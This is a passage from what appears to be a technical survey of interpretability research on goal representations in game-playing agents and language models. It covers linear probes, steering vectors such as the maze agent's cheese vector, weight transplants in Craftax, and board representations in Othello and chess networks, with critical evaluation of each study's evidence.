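|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −7 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | −3 | 14 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 3 | 14 | 10 |

The agent makes the same move every time, although the probe always finds the coin. Switching off either unit would ruin the agent's timing at the gate, so proving that the agent needs these units wouldn't show that it uses the coin's position.

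A linear probe can also find information that training did not put there. For example, two units with arbitrary weights might compute 0.3x + 0.8c and 0.5x − 0.2c, where c is the coin's position. Half of the first minus three tenths of the second is 0.46c, so a probe can recover the coin's position from a network that has learned nothing. Three controls help detect such cases.

| Control | What a good score on the control would mean |
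|---|---|
| Probe the raw observation | The layer makes the candidate no easier to read than the picture does |
| Probe an untrained network with the same design | Training didn't create the information |
| Test on levels where the goal and its proxy disagree | The probe reads the candidate itself, and not something that usually accompanies it |

A good score on the first two controls doesn't rule out a goal, since an agent can pursue something that was visible all along, but it means the probe's success isn't evidence of the goal. The third control is the most useful here. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe for the position of the cheese in mazes where the cheese is always near the upper right corner. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the probe may still predict the corner. If it predicts the cheese's actual position while the agent walks to the corner, the agent has information about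 the cheese that it isn't acting on.

### Agents that switch between targets

One researcher trained a small agent in a way meant to make its goal easier to find. The agent moved around a 4 × 4 grid containing three keys and a moving obstacle. The blue key earned a reward close to 1 for 15 rounds of experience, then the purple key did for 15 rounds, and so on. Picking up either of the other keys earned 0.1. The agent's observations didn't show which key currently earned the higher reward, so adapting to each switch required changing its weights.

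By the end of most phases, the agent averaged between 0.9 and 0.95 on the current key. Early in training, it had needed more than 15 rounds to reach 0.9 on either key. Ten random seeds gave similar results, though some runs got worse for a while. The researcher hypothesised that one part of the network specifies the key and the rest handles movement. They planned to look for that part in saved copies of the actor, but reported these results before starting the search.

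The quick switching is good evidence that skills carried over between phases. It is weaker evidence that the goal is stored in one part of the network, because small changes spread over the whole network could have the same effect. Comparing a blue-phase copy with a purple-phase copy would show which weights differ, but weights also drift with further training. To correct for this drift, an experimenter would need to subtract the differences between two copies from separate blue phases.

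The game Heist is better suited to probing because the agent's target changes within an episode while its weights stay fixed. The agent has to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, applied linear probes to each layer of an agent trained on Heist, trying to read the current target and the direction in which to move.

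| Layer | Current target (%) | Direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| Convolutional 2 | 96.6 | 42.7 |
| Convolutional 3 | 99.3 | 63.6 |
| Convolutional 4 | 97.6 | 51.7 |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5 | 62.9 |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8 | 67.3 |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4 | 21.1 |

The thesis interprets this as two stages, in which the network first identifies the target and then works out how to reach it. The scores for the target are less impressive than they look, though, because in ordinary levels the target is always the first object in the sequence that is still on the screen. A probe could therefore get nearly everything right by detecting which keys are left. Levels without locks offer a way to check, since the agent could go straight to the gem but still took the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time. If the probe predicted a different target in the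 remaining levels, and the agent then went to it, that would be much better evidence that the probe had found what the agent was heading for.

The low scores also need careful interpretation, because the probe seems to have missed information that was present in both the first and last layers. In the first layer, the probe did no better than chance at identifying the target, although some single channels (each a set of units that respond to one pattern anywhere in the image) detected the blue key with over 90 per cent accuracy. In the last layer, the direction was also at chance, even though the agent's choice of action comes from that layer.

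A more controlled comparison used a T-shaped maze in which the agent followed the same path each time and only the object at the end changed. The same channels responded to all three keys and to the gem, at different average strengths. As the agent moved, the activations for different objects rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth. The network apparently distinguishes the objects by how strongly shared channels respond, instead of reserving a channel for each. Because changing the object changes both its appearance and the agent's target, this comparison can't show which of the two the activations reflect.

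Finding such information is only useful if it leads to a way to control the agent. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports little success in redirecting an agent in the game Craftax using probes for its intermediate goals.

### A language model crossing a grid

Arghal and colleagues also tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they had probed. The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model had no strong bias towards particular layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

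When the researchers then removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. In the earlier grids with two equally short routes, placing a key on one route lowered the success rate from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The prompt also explained how to use keys, which may have encouraged the detours.

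Their map probe took as input the activations at three positions in the text, between the grid and the model's reasoning. It was also given the coordinates of the cell to label, an approach loosely based on earlier probes of a network trained on Othello. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units labelled 75.7 per cent of cells correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The better probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true cells, even on the largest grids. Its predictions for walls were much less precise.

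A linear probe that receives activations and coordinates in one list can only add up a contribution from each. If the goal moves, the activations change the score for "goal" by the same amount in every cell, so the probe can't identify the new goal cell. It would fail even if the network stored the goal's position linearly, so the gap between the two probes doesn't establish that the model encodes the map non-linearly, as Arghal and colleagues conclude. Predicting the distance to the goal doesn't require comparing activations with coordinates, and there linear probes did nearly as well as the non-linear ones, with an average error of 3.4 steps against 3.2 before reasoning.

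The decoded maps explained many of the agent's mistakes, but the true grid predicted its moves better overall. On average, about 87 per cent of moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded one. The researchers attribute the difference to reducing a blurred map to a single best guess. When they allowed three or more candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the share of moves that counted as optimal rose above the true grid's, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count.

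They also tried to decode plans. They trained a small transformer on 3,000 runs to read activations from three positions and predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a route by extending its own earlier predictions. On 300 test runs, the best decoder got the first move right in 41.5 per cent of cases using activations from before the agent reasoned, and in 66.5 per cent using activations from after the reasoning, just before the agent answered. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning gave better results, with the first five moves correct in 7.3 per cent of cases. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75 per cent before the reasoning to about 60 per cent after it.

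Getting five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, against about 0.1 per cent for random guessing, may not be evidence of a plan, because routes across a grid often repeat a move. If each move repeated the last with probability 0.7, a decoder that predicted the first move with 41.5 per cent accuracy and repeated that prediction for the other four would get all five right in 0.415 × 0.7⁴, or about 10 per cent, of cases. A fairer baseline would be a decoder that receives only the next move, or only the grid. Arghal and colleagues report one control, in which a four-layer decoder was not consistently better than a two-layer one. This is evidence against the decoder working out the route itself, although the larger decoder may have overfitted.

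The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from a broad picture of the grid towards the next action. This fits the numbers and the task, since the model had to give only one move at a time. They also note that after reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1. The decoder still missed that move a third of the time, so its poor results on longer sequences are weak evidence that the model had no plan beyond its next move.

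It is also unclear what the map probe's "goal" label means, since the experimenters trained the probe to find the symbol that marked the goal square. The grids with useless keys would provide a test. In runs where the agent moved towards the key, the probe would be tracking the agent's target if the decoded goal also moved towards the key, or the prompt if the decoded goal stayed on the goal square.

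### Looking for a goal in the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave readable traces inside a network. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clouds of points, but the positions of the clouds differed between tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both kinds of classifier performed at chance once there were enough networks for a reliable result. They attribute this to multiple realisability, the idea that very different internal arrangements can achieve the same thing.

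Comparing raw weights across networks is an especially hard version of the problem. The 10 units of a hidden layer can be put in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes. In a linear network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next also leaves the output unchanged. The third unit in one network therefore needn't correspond to the third unit in another, and a classifier that takes raw weights as input has to recognise the same function in a huge number of forms.

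An activation probe within one agent avoids this problem because the order of the units is fixed, so the probe compares each unit with itself across many states. The failure on raw weights is therefore little evidence against such probes. But it is a reason to expect that a probe trained on one agent will fail on another with a different random seed, so experimenters should train a separate probe for each agent.

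The chance-level result doesn't show that the weights lacked the information either. The weights determine a network's answers, so running each network on a few well-chosen points should reveal which task it learned, unless a single boundary solved both. Sorting points into two groups also doesn't involve steering towards an outcome, so it's only loosely comparable to the goal of an agent in a maze.

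Rajcic and Søgaard's second argument applies more directly to activations. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Cheese is then its goal partly because of its surroundings. Similarly, in the colour experiments described earlier, agents trained to find a yellow line may have been following brightness in a single colour channel. A probe labelled "position of the yellow object" could succeed in such an agent even though the label would be wrong.

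### Classifying how goal-directed a network is

A classifier might do better at recognising whether a network pursues goals in general than at naming a particular one. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare three ways of generating a policy for a small artificial world:

- choose an action at random for each state;
- give every transition a random reward, then find a policy that is optimal or nearly so;
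- do the same, but give rewards to only some of the transitions.

A policy is more goal-directed, on their definition, if the second or third method is much more likely to produce it than the first. With the first two methods, the measure is

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions).

There are far too many reward functions to calculate this directly. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to predict which method produced each policy. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from random rewards, then G = p / (1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 scores 4, and one with p = 0.5, which the classifier considers equally likely to have come from either method, scores 1.

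The experiment used 10,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, where the agent could always choose to stay in its current state. The classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put. Policies it rated as more goal-directed did so less often and kept more other states within reach.

They used a looser analogy for language models. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring some on every token (a word or piece of a word) as a counterpart to frequent rewards, and others on one random token per sequence as a counterpart to rare rewards. They then trained a classifier on the copies' activations and tested it on copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems. The classifier rated the copies scored on one token as the most sparsely trained, followed by those scored on ten tokens, then those scored on every token.

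This classifier worked across separately trained networks, which Rajcic and Søgaard had failed to achieve with raw weights. A likely reason is that the networks all started as copies of the same model, so their units still corresponded.

It is less clear what the classifier detected. The experiment doesn't show that the one-token copies pursue goals more than the others do. The classifier may instead have detected how much fine-tuning had changed each model, which could produce the same ranking because the one-token copies received much less feedback from each sequence. Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary. To check this, one could stop training the every-token copies once their weights had changed about as much as those of the one-token copies, then see whether the classifier could still tell the two groups apart.

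## Editing activations and weights to redirect an agent

A probe can find the position of the cheese in an agent's activations without showing that the agent uses it. Editing tests this more directly. The experimenter changes only the activations or weights that seem to specify the target, then watches where the agent goes. If they represent the goal, the agent should head for a new destination and still get there competently.

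### What an edit can show

The agent in the corridor example was known to store its target cell in a few units. With a real network, the experimenter would only suspect this, and changing the number in those units from 10 to 3 could have several outcomes.

| What the agent does after the edit | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Walks competently to cell 3 | The units specify the target, or they record the position of an object that the agent pursues |
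| Still walks to cell 10 | The agent doesn't use these units, or other units hold the same information |
| Walks into the shut gate | The edit damaged a skill |
| Wanders about | The edit damaged a skill, or it removed the old target without supplying a new one |

An edit to activations affects a single pass through the network, from one observation to one action, so the experimenter has to repeat it at every step. An edit to the weights lasts until someone reverses it.

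The idea behind some of this work comes from Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, who proposed that engineers could make an AI system pursue what they intend by "retargeting the search" inside it:

1. Find the system's internal concept of whatever the engineers want it to pursue.
2. Find the internal search process that works out how to reach a target.
3. Connect the search to that concept, either by rewiring the network or by setting the search's input.

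The proposal assumes that the system has learned concepts people can identify, and that its search can be given different targets. Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption could fail, and that even if both hold, the engineers would still have to choose the right target.

Commenters on the proposal objected that an efficient search relies on shortcuts that may suit only one goal. If the chess engine Stockfish were redirected to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its estimates of which moves tend to win would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Reversing the scoring in AlphaZero runs into the same difficulty. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a square roughly indicates how far away it is, whichever square is the goal. A table of exact distances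 to the exit would help only if the exit were the goal. How far a network can be retargeted therefore depends partly on which kind of shortcut it has learned.

Most of these experiments use model-free networks, which may not search at all. Retargeting such an agent means only getting it to use its existing skills to reach a different destination.

### When the maze agent goes for the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes passes it and heads for the top-right corner.

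To find out what the choice depends on, the researchers ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the usual region and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point, which they call the decision square. They then used logistic regression to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese from three distances:

- from the cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line;
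- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line.

Predictions based on the three distances were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting "cheese". That is a little under two fifths fewer errors. Increasing any of the three distances made the agent less likely to reach the cheese.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues several goals, and that its surroundings determine which one is active. This is plausible given the training, in which reaching the corner region wasn't enough to earn the reward. The cheese could be on any free square there, so the agent had to learn to approach the cheese once it was close. But the regression doesn't show whether the agent switches between two goals or has one goal with two parts. An agent that always valued both the cheese and the corner,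 and preferred shorter routes, would also choose between them according to distance.

They also argue that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it, because straight-line distance helps to predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps, and an efficient agent's choice would depend only on the steps. This evidence is weaker, since leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. When they repeated the analysis on 13 agents trained with corner regions of different sizes, this distance had no effect or a slightly positive one in four of them.

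### Eleven channels that track the cheese

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids while moving the cheese and found 11 channels with positive values at the cheese's position.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, the researchers ran it in one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Otherwise, the agent should act as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

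The 60 per cent of choices that stayed the same are only weak evidence against the channels' influence on the agent, because the new position sometimes lies in the same direction as the old one, and sometimes the agent was going to the corner anyway.

The researchers also compared these channels with 11 others chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. This gives much smaller numbers because the agent has no real choice on most squares.

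| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place (%) | Cheese in a random place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 11 other channels | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the channels that seemed to track it. But replacing those channels had a noticeable effect even when the cheese was in the same place, so they probably carry other information too. Mini and colleagues add that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's actions.

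### Redirecting the agent with one number

If a positive value in channel 55 marks the cheese, adding one elsewhere should attract the agent to a square without cheese. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting a single activation in that channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze, and leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze, even past real cheese, but at other times it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

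They measured this with a normalised path probability. For the shortest path of t steps to a target square, it is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where each p is the probability that the agent takes the correct step. If three steps have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.3, the product is 0.22 and P is 0.68. Taking the root makes short and long paths comparable.

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 over all target squares when the researchers edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3 per cent of the time, or 2.6 per cent with a probability of 0.695. It could still arrive after some detours, so P is not a success rate. One member of the team, who had not run the statistics, guessed that edits to about 11 activations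 would succeed half the time for the top left corner and 14 per cent of the time for the bottom right.

Editing raised the path probability at every distance from the agent's usual route to the top right corner, though squares further from that route remained harder to reach. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have ways of locating the cheese besides the 11 channels.

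### Adding and subtracting steering vectors

Instead of choosing the numbers by hand, an experimenter can take them from two runs of the network. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations with the agent at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it. The difference is a steering vector, which they call the cheese vector:

v = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start).

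They then replaced the activations A with A + αv at every step, using α = −1 to subtract the vector and α = +1 to add it.

Subtracting v at the starting square simply gives the activations for a maze without cheese. Elsewhere this result isn't guaranteed, because the agent's position also affects the activations. Yet in tests on 100 mazes, subtracting v throughout made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's movements somewhat incoherent.

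The researchers also computed a second vector, this one for the top-right corner. They altered each maze so that its path reached further up into the top right, recorded the activations, and subtracted the activations for the original maze.

| Edit | Effect at the decision square |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on going to the cheese |
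| Add the corner vector | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | No less likely to go to the corner |

If the vectors controlled how much the agent wanted each target, adding and subtracting them should have had opposite effects. A simpler explanation for the cheese vector is that subtracting it hides the cheese from the network. Adding it would then do little, because the network already detects the cheese. With the vector subtracted, the agent often behaved exactly as it did in the same maze without cheese, though there were a few exceptions. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, as we would expect if the vector cancelled the network's signal for cheese at a particular location.

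The corner vector is harder to explain. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for reaching the corner and that adding the vector raises this priority. If so, subtracting the vector should lower it. Perhaps several parts of the network push the agent towards the corner, and the subtraction affects only one of them. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

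### A goal or a belief about where the cheese is

Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but a reader of their early results asked whether channel 55 might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Changing that belief could redirect the agent without changing its goal, just as a convincing plastic cheese can draw a mouse through a maze without changing what the mouse wants.

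One of the researchers replied that "motivation" has to reduce to ordinary computation at some level, and that the part of a network that draws the agent to a place will include the part that locates that place. Another pointed out that different cheese-tracking channels seem to trigger pursuit under slightly different conditions. Both points are reasonable, but they only support the claim that the channels are part of a mechanism for pursuing cheese, not that they specify what the agent is pursuing.

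The agent's behaviour favours the belief interpretation. In some mazes, it walks past the cheese to the corner. If channel 55 specified the agent's destination, it should point to the corner in those mazes, but it marks the cheese wherever the cheese is. The agent also treats the edits like real cheese, tending to ignore both when they are far from its usual route. The channels therefore seem to supply a position to a cheese-seeking mechanism, while something else determines whether the agent goes there.

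An experimenter needs more than one kind of target to separate the two interpretations. If an edit makes the agent walk past visible cheese to a key, while a probe still gives the cheese's true position, the edit has changed what the agent pursues and not what it perceives. Mini and colleagues couldn't run this test because their maze contained only cheese.

An edit can also make an agent reach its intended target more often without making it pursue that target more. Another researcher found a channel in the last convolutional layer of the same network whose activity made the agent go up. In mazes like those in training, high activity nearly always meant that the path to the cheese led up. In other mazes, the agent still went up when activity was high but usually missed the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting the channel to zero raised the agent's success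 rate from 40 to 52 per cent. The edit had removed an upward push that was rarely useful in those mazes, but someone who recorded only the success rate might have concluded that it made the agent pursue the cheese more.

### An agent with several targets in turn

The Heist agent has more than one kind of target, since it collects three coloured keys in order and then a gem. The study that probed it also included attempts to redirect it, first in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm. Without intervention, the agent still strongly preferred the blue key.

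Steering vectors like those used on the cheese-seeking agent worked poorly, but adding the same number to every activation in a layer, a much cruder edit, worked better.

| Layer edited | Number added | Most notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 4 | +4.8 | Green key in 94% of runs |
| Convolutional 4 | −5.8 | Red key in 52% of runs |
| Convolutional 2 | +0.30 | Red key in 75% of runs |

Edits to the first layer could send the agent to the gem in 50 per cent of runs. The agent still navigated well under most edits, although it more often failed to collect anything when the added numbers were extreme.

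The researcher attributes this to what they call spatial gating. In some channels, strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object rise towards zero. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number to the whole layer would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next.

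This explains the switch to the green key, but not why a negative number leads to the red key in one layer and a positive number in another. The researcher acknowledges that it is hard to predict which number will select which object.

Setting activations to zero in chosen regions gave clearer results. When the researcher did this for three of the four arms, the agent went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing in the maze blocked the other three. Zero is within the normal range for these activations, so the edit didn't rely on extreme values. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to reliably keep the agent out of a region.

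The researcher then shuffled the objects between the arms, and the agent still avoided the edited regions, whichever objects they contained. So these channels seem to mark places worth visiting rather than encode a preference for a particular object. They may be closer to a record of the destination than channel 55 is, because the marks disappear as the agent completes each stage. But the edit redirects the agent by removing three places from consideration, as hiding the objects there might do, so that it pursues the one that remains.

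Each shared channel might have mixed separate signals for the different keys, so the researcher trained sparse autoencoders on two of the layers to check. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and it often separates signals that share a channel. The agent played about as well with the rewritten activations as with the originals, so little of importance was lost. But like the channels, a single feature could send the agent to different objects depending on its strength, and there was no separate feature for each key.

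Most of these results come from one saved copy of one agent, and the roles of individual channels shifted during training. The comparison with the cheese-seeking agent suggests that a network trained on several targets may represent them quite differently from a network trained on one, but the two networks also differed in size (5 convolutional layers against 15).

### Transplanting weights in Craftax

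Craftax is a much richer game, similar to Minecraft but two-dimensional. The agent gathers resources, makes tools, fights monsters, and earns rewards for a long list of achievements. *Searching for Goals* describes in full the attempt, mentioned earlier, to redirect an agent in this game. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights and a memory of past observations, trained with PPO for a billion steps. The researchers chose Craftax because they thought it might encourage long-range reasoning that they could redirect toward different goals.

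The researchers first trained linear probes to predict various goals that the agent might be pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the best next step obvious. When they used the probes' weights as steering vectors, the agent did not pursue the corresponding goals.

*Searching for Goals* concludes from the probes that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals. This conclusion is too strong because this control can't rule out a goal representation. The failed steering is better evidence, but it rules out only the directions these probes found, and the agent may use others.

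The researchers had more success with the weights:

1. They trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, for example only for killing cows. A penalty on changes to the weights kept most of them close to their original values.
2. They ranked the weights by how much they had changed.
3. They copied the most-changed weights into the original agent and left its other weights alone.
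4. They measured the edited agent's return under the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01 to 1 per cent of the network) from the retrained copy was enough to make the original agent do as well as that copy. Other new rewards were for tasks such as making torches and building bridges across water.

One interpretation is that the transplanted weights evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal, so changing the weights changes which goal the agent pursues. The researchers think it more likely that the agent has a collection of reflexes tied to particular goals. In that case, the original agent would already have had a routine such as "if there is coal nearby, mine it", and retraining would have strengthened that routine relative to the others. They found no common set of weights that they could redirect to any goal and no sign of retargetable long-range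 planning, but they describe the evidence as inconclusive.

The two interpretations predict different behaviour when the routine isn't enough. Suppose the cows are behind water, and the agent must gather stone to build a bridge to them. An agent that evaluates its actions by whether they lead to dead cows should start gathering stone, while an agent with a stronger cow-killing reflex should carry on as usual until it happens to see a cow within reach.

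A third possibility is that the transplanted weights didn't hold a goal before the retraining. A network can learn something new in fifty million steps, and the penalty favored storing it in few weights. The transplants would then show that a small change can redirect the agent, but not where its original goal was stored. The experimenters could test this by resetting the same weights in the original agent to their values from before its training. If these weights held its goals, the agent should stop pursuing its usual targets but still be able to move, fight and craft.

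### Checks on a successful edit

A successful edit would be more convincing if researchers also tried random edits of the same size, measured the agent's skill separately, compared the resulting activations with the network's normal ones, and tested targets that the agent never pursued in training.

Comparing an edit with random ones matters because a disturbed agent may reach the intended target by chance. If an edit sends an agent to the left arm of a maze in 40 per cent of runs, and random changes of the same size in the same layer do so in 35 per cent, the experimenter has learned little. For the Craftax agent, a good control would be to shuffle the changes among the transplanted weights, which would keep their number and size the same but destroy whatever the agent had learned in retraining.

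It is easiest to check whether an edit preserves an agent's skill when the experiment separates where the agent goes from whether it succeeds. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a grid in which two routes lead to the same goal. The researchers train a policy only to reach the goal, then edit its activations to make it prefer one route. This lets them see whether an edit changes the route without preventing the agent from arriving, and they include random edits as a baseline. For several of the methods they compare, they calculate steering vectors using only successful runs along each route. Otherwise, a vector meant to represent a route could partly represent success.

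Editing an agent can change its route without changing its goal. In some experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle game where an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) edits the agent's internal plan to discourage it from taking a short path and push it towards a longer one to the same boxes. To test whether an edit has changed the goal, an experimenter should therefore move the walls or the starting point afterwards. An agent with a new goal should find another route to its new destination, while an agent with only an edited plan may have no reason to go there.

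The size of an edit matters because a very large one can force an outcome that the network would normally reach in another way. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this on language models that had to track a changing state. Their successful steering vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in activations in one model and 26 times in another. When they reduced the vectors to a natural size, the effect largely disappeared. Inserting the activation the model would naturally have had at the steered layer produced less than 2 per cent of the effect of replacing activations in all the remaining layers. They conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the internal state the model normally uses.

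This concern also applies to some of the game experiments. When the Heist researcher set single activations by hand, most of the successful values were beyond the 99.9th percentile of the normal range. Swapping activations between mazes reduces the problem because the cheese-tracking channels contain values that the network produced. However, those values are still combined with the other activations from a different maze, and that combination did not occur in training.

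An edit that fails this check can still be useful for control. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) applies the technique to a frozen policy that controls several robots, using probes to select sparse-autoencoder features related to the behaviour the engineers want to change. For this purpose, whether the robots behave as required matters much more than whether the edit uses the same internal pathway as their ordinary decisions.

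The hardest test is redirecting an agent to a new target. The cheese-seeking agent can be drawn to empty squares, but only in roughly the places where it would have gone for cheese. The Heist agent switches among objects it had learned to collect. In Craftax, the researchers rewarded things that already helped the agent in the ordinary game, so it had probably practised all of them. They could instead retrain a copy to do something useless in the game, such as staying within two squares of water, and count how many weights they had to transplant. If the number was about the same as for killing cows, the agent would look more retargetable than the researchers believe. A much larger number would support their view that the agent has separate reflexes for the goals it met in training, but they would first have to check that the useless task wasn't just harder to learn.

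## World models and planning in game-playing networks

Researchers have decoded the positions of pieces, the strength of the players and moves several turns ahead from inside game-playing networks. In some cases they have also edited this information and changed the network's play as they predicted. They have had less success finding goals. The results above do not establish that a network has a goal, because it can represent the board (a belief), play well (a skill) or represent its next few moves (a plan) without containing anything that specifies which outcome it pursues.

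### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. The network was given only the squares played, not the board or the rules. After one version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent, so memorised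 games can't explain the result.

The researchers then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time in every layer of the network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore the original colour. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves and counted the errors.

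Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Suppose an activation is +1 for the player's own discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and a white disc gives the reverse, so the activation alone doesn't reveal the colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 99.6 per cent accurate in the best layer, compared with 75 per cent for one trained on the colours. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activations.

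| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Same, on boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence about beliefs, because the predictions follow the edited board even when no legal game could produce it. The network may not rely only on the board to predict moves, though. From about the middle of the game, it often found the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a shortcut works when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

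A network can model the board in this way without aiming to win. The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, which keep changing, so tracking the board is an efficient way to predict the next move. Random games contain no information about which moves are good, and the network's training score didn't depend on who won. Li and colleagues trained another version to predict moves in championship games, where the players were trying to win. Learning how strong players play would help that version predict their moves, but its score still depended only on those predictions, including predictions of the losing player's mistakes.

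### Board and skill in a chess network

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The network read each game's record one character at a time and predicted the next character. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of a square 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.7 per cent on an untrained network.

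Karvonen then chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the activations to simulate its removal from the board. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal without that piece from 40.5 to 92 per cent. The illegal moves made before the edit were mostly ones that moved the missing piece.

Weak and strong players make different moves, so estimating players' skill helps a network predict people's moves. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. One way Karvonen made a steering vector for skill was to subtract the average activations over 2,000 low-skill games from the average over 2,000 high-skill games. The edited network then played against the weakest level of Stockfish 16.

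| Starting position | Wins with no edit (%) | Vector added (%) | Vector subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
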